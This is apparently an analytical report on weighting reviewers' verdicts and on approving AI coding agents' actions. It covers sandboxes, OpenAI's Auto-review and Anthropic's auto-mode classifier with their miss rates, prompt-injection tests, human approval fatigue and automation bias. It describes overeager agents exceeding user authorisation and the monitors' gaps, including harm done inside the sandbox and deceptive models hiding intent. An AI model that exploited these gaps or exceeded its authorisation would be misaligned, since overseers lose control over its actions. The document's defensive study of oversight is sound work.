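The method normally needs at least three reviewers. Three reviewers have two error rates each, which makes seven unknowns with the base rate. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, just enough for an estimate. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

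Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied the approach to three radiologists who had each read chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills to check whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. The estimated detection rates were about 76%, 64% and 75%, and the estimated false alarm rates were 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. An estimated 5.4% of the men had the condition. A majority vote would clear any man flagged by only one radiologist, but with these estimates he has a 27% chance of having the condition if the first radiologist flagged him and a 6% chance if the second did.

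The detection rates were very uncertain, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Walter and Irwig also point out that the first and third radiologists may have looked better than the second because they made the same mistakes. The method assumes that reviewers make errors independently, so reviewers who agree with each other are rated as accurate. If most of a panel misses the same kind of defect, the one reviewer who notices it will seem unreliable. On Kohli's main set of questions, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

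It also needs plenty of data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) tested it on 30 random panels of five models that rated summaries, chatbot replies and translations, and measured how well the combined scores matched people's rankings. With only 50 items, it did worse than a plain average on all three tasks. Many of those ratings used several levels, so the method had many more error rates to estimate than it would with approve-or-reject verdicts. A review panel might therefore need fewer items.

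*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) suggests using the method more modestly, to rank items by how uncertain their verdicts are. A team could send the most uncertain outputs to a person, but it should still audit a random sample, because a shared mistake can produce a wrong verdict with low uncertainty.

### When to follow the best reviewer alone

A second opinion often can't improve a yes-or-no decision. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that if two independent reviewers are both better than chance, the best weighted rule is exactly as accurate as the better reviewer alone. The rule always follows the better reviewer, whose vote has the larger weight when the two disagree. This holds when both answers are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

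For larger panels under those conditions, Nitzan and Paroush prove that the best expert should decide alone if that expert's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and three who are right 70% of the time have 2.54 between them, so the three could not outvote the best reviewer even if they all agreed. A fourth would bring their total to 3.39, enough to overrule the best reviewer if all four agreed. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares following the best expert with majority voting when only the general spread of abilities is known. Under its assumptions, following the best expert is far more likely to be the optimal rule, especially on large panels.

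When reviewers share errors, the case for following just one of them is stronger, because the others' verdicts should get less weight. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's main test, removing that judge alone made the majority more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

The main difficulty is knowing who is best, since the reviewer with the top score on 30 planted defects may just have been lucky.

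Weak reviewers can still be useful when a team wants an accurate probability instead of a yes or no. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with the five most accurate judges from each panel, using items with known answers to correct both groups' combined probabilities. After this correction, the full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks, partly because disagreement from weaker judges showed which items were difficult. Even a judge who is right only 30% of the time is useful in theory, since reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time. Without the correction, dropping weak judges could improve the results. A team with a cost threshold needs good probabilities, so it should keep a weak reviewer if it has enough known answers to learn how to weight that reviewer's verdicts.

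### When evidence should override the votes

Weighting reviewers by past accuracy makes sense when their verdicts are the only information available. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that committee members can judge an opinion by its content if it rests on facts that its holder can share, but only by the holder's reputation if it rests on intuition. A reviewer who provides an input that crashes the program has shared a fact that anyone can check.

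The likelihood ratio supports letting a reproducible failure settle the matter. Suppose a reviewer can produce a failing case that a program then reproduces for 30% of defective outputs, and that this also happens for 0.2% of sound outputs because the reviewer misunderstood the requirement. The failing case multiplies the odds of a defect by 150. Even if A and B have both approved the work, the probability of a defect is then 92%, and it would take 15 more independent approvals like B's to cancel the effect of the failing case.

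The argument against this rule is that a real failure is not always a defect. The program may never have to accept the input that caused it, or the reviewer may have tested a copy with the wrong settings. Shen and colleagues' stricter tests, for example, often covered behaviour that the original request did not clearly call for. If any failure blocked the work automatically, a reviewer told to find faults could stop almost anything by trying strange enough inputs.

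When a reviewer reports a failure, a program can check whether it happens again in a clean environment. If it does, someone has to compare it with the acceptance criteria. If the failure violates one of them, the work should go back, however many reviewers approved it. If the criteria don't cover the case, the person who asked for the work should decide, because reviewers can't determine what that person wanted by voting.

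Evidence in favour of the work can also override an objection, but only on the point it covers. If a reviewer says a refund is missing, a fresh database query that finds the refund is enough to reject that objection. But if the work fails on a particular input, even a hundred passing tests don't outweigh that failure when none of them used that input.

An objection without evidence should trigger a check instead of blocking the work or being outvoted. When reviewer A rejects the work and reviewer B approves it, the chance of a defect is close to even. If releasing a defect causes a loss of 20 units, holding the work back is the better guess, but it still loses 0.49 units on average because the work may be sound. A check that establishes whether there is a defect is therefore worth up to 0.49 units.

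By the same reasoning, a conclusive check is worth up to 0.93 units when both reviewers approve, because without it the team would have to hold back work that is probably sound to stay within the 5% limit. It is worth only 0.09 units when both reject.

If nobody can check an objection with reasonable effort, it should count as an ordinary rejection, weighted by how accurate the reviewer's past rejections have been.

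### Abstentions, confidence and severity

An abstention should not count as an approval. The usual treatment is to leave it out of the sum, as Li does with missing verdicts, which is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. In a vote, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe the equivalent as counting an abstention as half a vote for each side.

An abstention can be treated as no evidence only if the reviewer abstains equally often on sound and defective work. If a reviewer abstains on 20% of defective outputs and 5% of sound ones, an abstention multiplies the odds of a defect by 4. The approval ratio must also change, because the outputs on which the reviewer abstained no longer count as approvals.

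Abstentions can also make a reviewer look better than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch let most of their judges answer "cannot assess" and left those cases out when they calculated accuracy. That is a reasonable way to measure the remaining verdicts, but a reviewer that skipped every hard case would score well. A team should therefore record the abstention rate next to the other rates.

Stated confidence is useful if the team treats each level as a separate verdict. Suppose a reviewer returns "reject, certain" for 30% of defective outputs and 1% of sound ones, and "reject, unsure" for 30% of defective outputs and 9% of sound ones. "Reject, certain" multiplies the odds that an output is defective by 30, and "reject, unsure" multiplies them by 3.3. If the reviewer didn't state confidence, any rejection would multiply them by 6. These multipliers come from the reviewer's record, so it doesn't matter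 whether the reviewer means 99% or 80% by "certain".

In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, both classifiers' confidence helped to identify their errors on six of seven sets of rating tasks. But other judges usually repeated the classifiers' most confident errors. Confidence can therefore help to weight one reviewer's verdicts, but several confident reviewers may still share a mistake.

The severity of a suspected fault should change how much risk the team accepts, not its estimate of how likely the fault is. If a leak of payment data would do 500 times as much harm as holding back sound work, the team should hold the work when the probability of that fault exceeds 0.2%. For a clumsy sentence that does half as much harm as a delay, the limit is 67%. With a single limit for all defects, the team would either release dangerous work or hold back work over minor faults.

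Detection rates can also differ by severity. In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.2 detected 46% of severe defects and 27% of medium ones. If it also flagged 5% of sound work, its approval would multiply the odds of a severe defect by 0.57 and those of a medium one by 0.77. A team with enough data can calculate the two risks separately and release the work only if their combined expected loss is lower than the loss from holding it back.

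## Approving risky actions before they run

Weighing reviewers' verdicts helps only while the team can still hold the work back. A code change can wait for a decision, but an agent may also delete files, pay an invoice, publish a page or send out private data while it works. Those actions take effect before a reviewer sees the finished output.

Some harmful actions are easier to reverse than others. A team can restore a deleted file if somebody kept a copy. Recovering a payment takes the cooperation of the recipient or a bank, and taking down a published page does not remove the copies readers have made. A data leak is especially hard to catch afterwards because it may change nothing in the agent's output. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that when an agent has sent data to the wrong place, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

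Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system that shows an agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them, using 682 tasks in which the obvious way to meet a reasonable request causes harm. The agent did harm in 21.2% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. The two agents ran in different software, so the small gap does not show that letting an agent undo changes increases harm. Undoing file changes can't help once the agent has sent a password to an outside server.

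### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The operating system restricts which folders the agent can change and which servers it can contact, and the same limits apply to any program the agent starts. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and an agent with open file access could get around the network limit. The agent can work within these limits without asking for permission. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

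Limits on an agent's access can be set according to the risk. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, can be given read-only access to a folder, or permission to write files there but not delete them. Anthropic also keeps the user's passwords and access keys outside Cowork's sandbox, so the agent can't leak them. Permission to contact a website is broader than it looks, because the agent can then use everything the site offers, including uploads.

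OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for its approval system, advises teams to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine actions need approval. A team might add one scratch folder to it or allow one exact test command. But allowing every command that begins with "python" would largely remove the boundary, because a Python program can do almost anything.

In the country-code example, the agent could develop its script on a copy of the database inside the sandbox without any approvals. Only updating the live table would require approval, and a person or model with a single request to judge can examine it properly.

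### OpenAI's reviewing agent

In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second agent can take over the approval of actions that cross the boundary. The process has five steps:

1. Codex works inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews the actions that the sandbox permits.
2. When Codex needs to cross the boundary, for example to reach the network or edit a file elsewhere, it requests approval for that exact action.
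3. The reviewing agent receives the request with a short transcript of the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and results. It can also make read-only checks of its own, but rarely does.
4. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely harm. It then approves or refuses the action and gives a reason. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.
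5. After a refusal, Codex must find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user. It may not pursue the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

A user can overrule a refusal, but only for that one action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of refusal.

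Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) why OpenAI separates the working agent from the reviewer. The working agent, Codex, is optimised to complete the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer does not receive Codex's hidden reasoning, but it does receive the updates Codex writes for the user, so a persuasive update could still influence the verdict.

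OpenAI published a snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use, which it calls illustrative. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The snapshot is good evidence that the design reduces interruptions but provides little evidence about safety, because OpenAI does not report whether the seven refused actions were dangerous or whether any of the 713 approved ones were.

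OpenAI measured the reviewer's safety on synthetic *overeager* actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user authorised. These included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved themselves, so its false alarm rate is probably below 1%, provided the users were usually right.

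### Anthropic's classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar system called auto mode. It decides on each tool call, whether or not a sandbox is in use. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, an action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions:

1. If the action matches a rule that the user has set, the rule allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands.
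2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the working folder, it goes ahead without review. Some protected files are exempt from this shortcut.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model, judges everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns the reason, usually as the name of a rule, and can look for another way.
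5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again.

The fifth step needs a person present. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, repeated blocks ended a run if nobody was there to ask. According to the later documentation, such a run continues without the blocked actions. A team that leaves agents unattended should therefore search the record for blocked actions, in case the agent finished without a step the task needed.

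The classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in the current version, the project's standing instructions. It does not see the agent's own text, in which the agent might argue for the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions that somebody planted to mislead a model.

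Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Without the tool results, the classifier can't check whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" got that ID from a query or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer could check this because it receives the results, but that also exposes it to any misleading text they may contain.

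A user message such as "don't push" makes the classifier block actions that the default rules would allow. An approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch whose history the agent may overwrite. The classifier reads these instructions from the conversation each time, so an instruction may be lost if the software shortens a long conversation. A fixed rule in the settings is safer for actions the agent must never take.

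### How much the classifier misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flagged and makes the final decision.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
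|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

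*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports later tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. The 7% can't replace the earlier 17%, because these attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, while the earlier cases came from agents that were trying to help.

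Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions planted in outside content could make agents do irreversible harm. No attempt succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference came from the models. Without any approval system, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models and 19.03% against OpenAI's. Auto-review therefore stopped many attacks, while auto mode had very few to stop because almost none succeeded without it. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

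An independent test was less favourable to auto mode. In *Shall We Approve?*, agents in auto mode did harm in 14.8% of the 682 tasks, compared with 19.7% without approval, but they completed fewer tasks safely (44.0% against 57.4%). The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, and the agent without approval ran in different software, so the figures are only a rough guide to how the product performs.

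The study also found that an approver that reads only a command can't always tell what the command will do, a weakness that a better model may not fix. For example, a command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what the command does.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox without network access. A model then reads a short report of what the command changed, what it tried to contact and which sensitive files it read, and decides whether to allow it. If the model refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper reduced harm on the 682 tasks to 6.7%.

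The researchers also wrote 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that uses the same request and command. With the report of effects, Caper left harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without the report, the same model had no evidence of which tasks called for caution. It left harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

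The trial run added only about half a second to each approved command. But it works only for effects that a sandbox can contain and reverse, which excludes real payments and messages to customers. A program may also behave differently when it runs again.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Many developers still approve each action themselves. To compare them with auto mode, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

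The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts of the disagreements make it possible to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (about 5%). The classifier blocked 88% of the commands that the testers approved.

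People stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

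Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because users may reject a plan simply to improve it. Reviewing plans is still probably a better use of people's attention than approving individual commands, because a plan describes what the agent intends in terms a person can judge, and it arrives once instead of dozens of times.

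Other studies find that people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect habit, tiredness or time pressure. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

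Many developers who review agents' code carefully still approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more actions, though the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

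### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product, and the result supported a decision to make auto mode the default. The classifier is built to block clearly dangerous commands, so this test may have been easier for it than the borderline cases in the March results. The experiment also did not measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although the 0.4% false alarm rate in March suggests that auto mode does not do this.

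The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone paid to finish a task in a test environment may reasonably approve a command that they would refuse on their own computer. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study without that commercial interest, found that people can do much better. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who reviewed only the ten actions that a model had passed to them, which included all seven, blocked 53.9%.

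Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so an artificial setting alone does not explain a rate as low as 13.6%. They faced at most 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language and giving the data, recipient or amount. Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands, often after many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but they suggest that people need prompts to be few and to describe the consequences clearly.

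Letting people set their own rules in advance did not help. A third group in Yan's study could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Overall they blocked about 40%, fewer than either of the other groups.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike testers, these users had a stake in the outcome. But they chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

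The evidence supports using a classifier for the many routine requests that people would otherwise approve without reading. It does not show that a classifier is better than a person who examines one important request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

### Harm that neither system can see

Both companies say their systems reduce risk but don't guarantee safety. In its own tests, OpenAI found cases in which people or programs misled the reviewer into approving a command. If an action must never happen, the sandbox or a fixed rule has to make it impossible.

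Neither system reviews everything inside its boundary. OpenAI's reviewer judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can damage any file it already has permission to change. Anthropic's classifier skips ordinary edits in the working folder because developers can inspect and reverse them later with version control. Harmful code can therefore enter a project without triggering either reviewer, so somebody has to catch it when reviewing the finished work.

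OpenAI also warns that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic says its classifier can stop a deceptive model if the action itself breaks a rule, but that if every action looks harmless, only a separate system that monitors the model's reasoning might reveal the intent.

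An honest mistake can get through in the same way. In the country-code example, an agent with approval to update the live table could write "GR" instead of "GB" into all 412 rows. Every write would be to an authorised row and column, so an approver who saw only the command to run the script would have no reason to stop it. Comparing the table before and after the run would reveal the error at once.

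## When a person must review the finished work

In the country-code example, a model can use the customers' addresses to find the nine who live in Ukraine, but the addresses don't show whether the shop still sells there or meant to close those customers' accounts. The person who asked for the change may know or know whom to ask.

### What a person can add

People often step in because they know requirements they did not write down. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the leading reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% named risky or destructive commands. A model can catch some of these problems by reading the specification, but it has little information to judge by where the specification omits what the person wanted.

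A person can also accept a risk, which the earlier formulas can only estimate. A reviewer can accept it on others' behalf only if they have the authority to delay the release.

Finally, a person can answer for the work afterwards. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones and paid more attention to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. Accountability may also make people check more carefully. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. They also cite a warning about the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. It is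 fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if they had enough time and evidence to judge the work.

None of this makes a person better at finding faults, and a single human reviewer misses many, as described earlier. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews did not help expert developers find more of the severe faults. A team that adds a person at the end only to look for faults may gain little.

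### How much people still read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. They reached it in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

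| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The published figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

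The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. However, reverts don't reveal defects that nobody has noticed or code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusual in not limiting its spending on AI tools.

In public projects, comparisons between AI-written and human-written changes depend heavily on which projects researchers include. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in projects that had both kinds, 29% of the AI-written pull requests and 35% of the human-written ones received no review. Based on their counts, a person helped review about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones.

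People's comments in those reviews differed more. About 26% of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Some of the remaining comments were remarks like "thanks" rather than assessments of the code.

Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. Over that period, the number of comments human reviewers left per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of its original level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers may be reading less closely, though a large change can also need fewer comments per line than a small one. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter often used automation, and the share of their pull requests that got a human review fell below 30%.

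Developers seem to spend longer reviewing code when they believe AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at those passages, though the length of their eye movements, which indicates how thoroughly somebody reads, did not change. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped anyone find faults.

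A label doesn't give reviewers more time, however. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 52% of developers said they carefully review most or all of their agents' code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with that code.

### When a machine has already given its opinion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can affect a person who signs off an agent's work, because they have usually seen the agent's report and often a model's review as well.

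Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people solved reasoning puzzles. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

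Professional training does not remove the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

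Training people to use AI does not fully protect them from accepting its wrong advice. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Those who received wrong AI advice in three cases scored 14 points lower than those whose advice was always right. Some of that gap reflects the good advice they did not get, so the trial doesn't show that they did worse than they would have without AI.

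The effort each answer requires of the reviewer also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting an agent's work often takes extra effort too, because the reviewer must write an explanation and wait for another attempt, while approving it takes one click.

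These experiments used puzzles, labelling tasks and medical cases, with far more wrong suggestions than a good agent would make. The size of the effect for finished agent work is unclear. Rarer errors could do less harm in total, but they could also make people less watchful.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the Commission's summary, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The wording published by the consultancy DATUREX includes the power to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

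Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, but paragraph 5 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from camera footage. According to *Article 14 human oversight*, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

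The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Both know that the system has reported a match, so automation bias could affect both.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. They will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that corrects a shop's country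 codes normally would not.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* explains that in practice this can mean anything from two separate checks to one nurse confirming what the other has already said. The nurses' signatures don't show which kind of check took place.

Evidence that the rule works is thin. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse prevented about one error in every 1,160 doses, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises a later systematic review that found too little evidence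 to say that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the nurses checked independently, so the rule may work better than the results suggest when people follow it.

People often don't complete the checks they are asked to do. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. On real wards, interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse make double-checks harder to complete.

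Double-checking fewer drugs might catch more errors. In an Italian survey, *Medical error in neonatal units*, double-checks during preparation detected more errors when staff limited them to the most dangerous drugs than when they checked everything. Units that check selectively may differ in other ways, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices also recommends selective checks, to stop checking from becoming a ritual. Approvals could become a ritual too if a team required two for every change an agent makes.

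### Making the review real

Researchers have tested some remedies for superficial review more thoroughly than others, and mostly in fields other than agents' work.

| Measure | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the machine's verdict | Experiments | Often reduces automation bias, but not always |
| Ask for decisions on a few named points | An experiment on one such point, security | Reviewers found far more of the vulnerabilities |
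| Show the evidence and open doubts | Experiments | Helps if checking is easy |
| Keep changes small | Survey answers | 55% of developers find large changes hard to review |
| Limit the load | Observation of one company | Silent approvals doubled as the load doubled |
| Plant test cases | Recommendation, with indirect support from an experiment on feedback | Not shown to keep reviewers of agents' work alert |

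The order in which a person sees things is easy to change. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI summaries influenced people's opinions of products more when they came before customers' reviews than after. The position of the customers' reviews made no difference. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric violence. None of the three methods used to make them think before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced bias. A written first judgment is still useful as a record, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how often it differs from the machine's verdict.

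A sign-off request should then ask about matters that need a person. "Approve changes to 412 rows?" invites a click. For the country-code task, a better request might say:

1. Nine customers on the list have addresses in Ukraine. Should they become "GB" or "UA", or should somebody contact them first?
2. No customer has paid since the change. Should the team wait for a test payment or accept the risk?
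3. The old import tool still runs every night and may write "UK" again. Who will fix it, and by when?

Each question should link to the rows or log entries behind it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. The person should see the request and the output and write down any concerns before reading the questions. Otherwise they may look only at the points the questions raise, as developers did with the automated reviews described earlier.

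A warning from other models can also help. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in half the cases. Some doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of the advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors. The light would do harm if all three models made the same error as ChatGPT, so reviewers should see it only after forming their own judgment.

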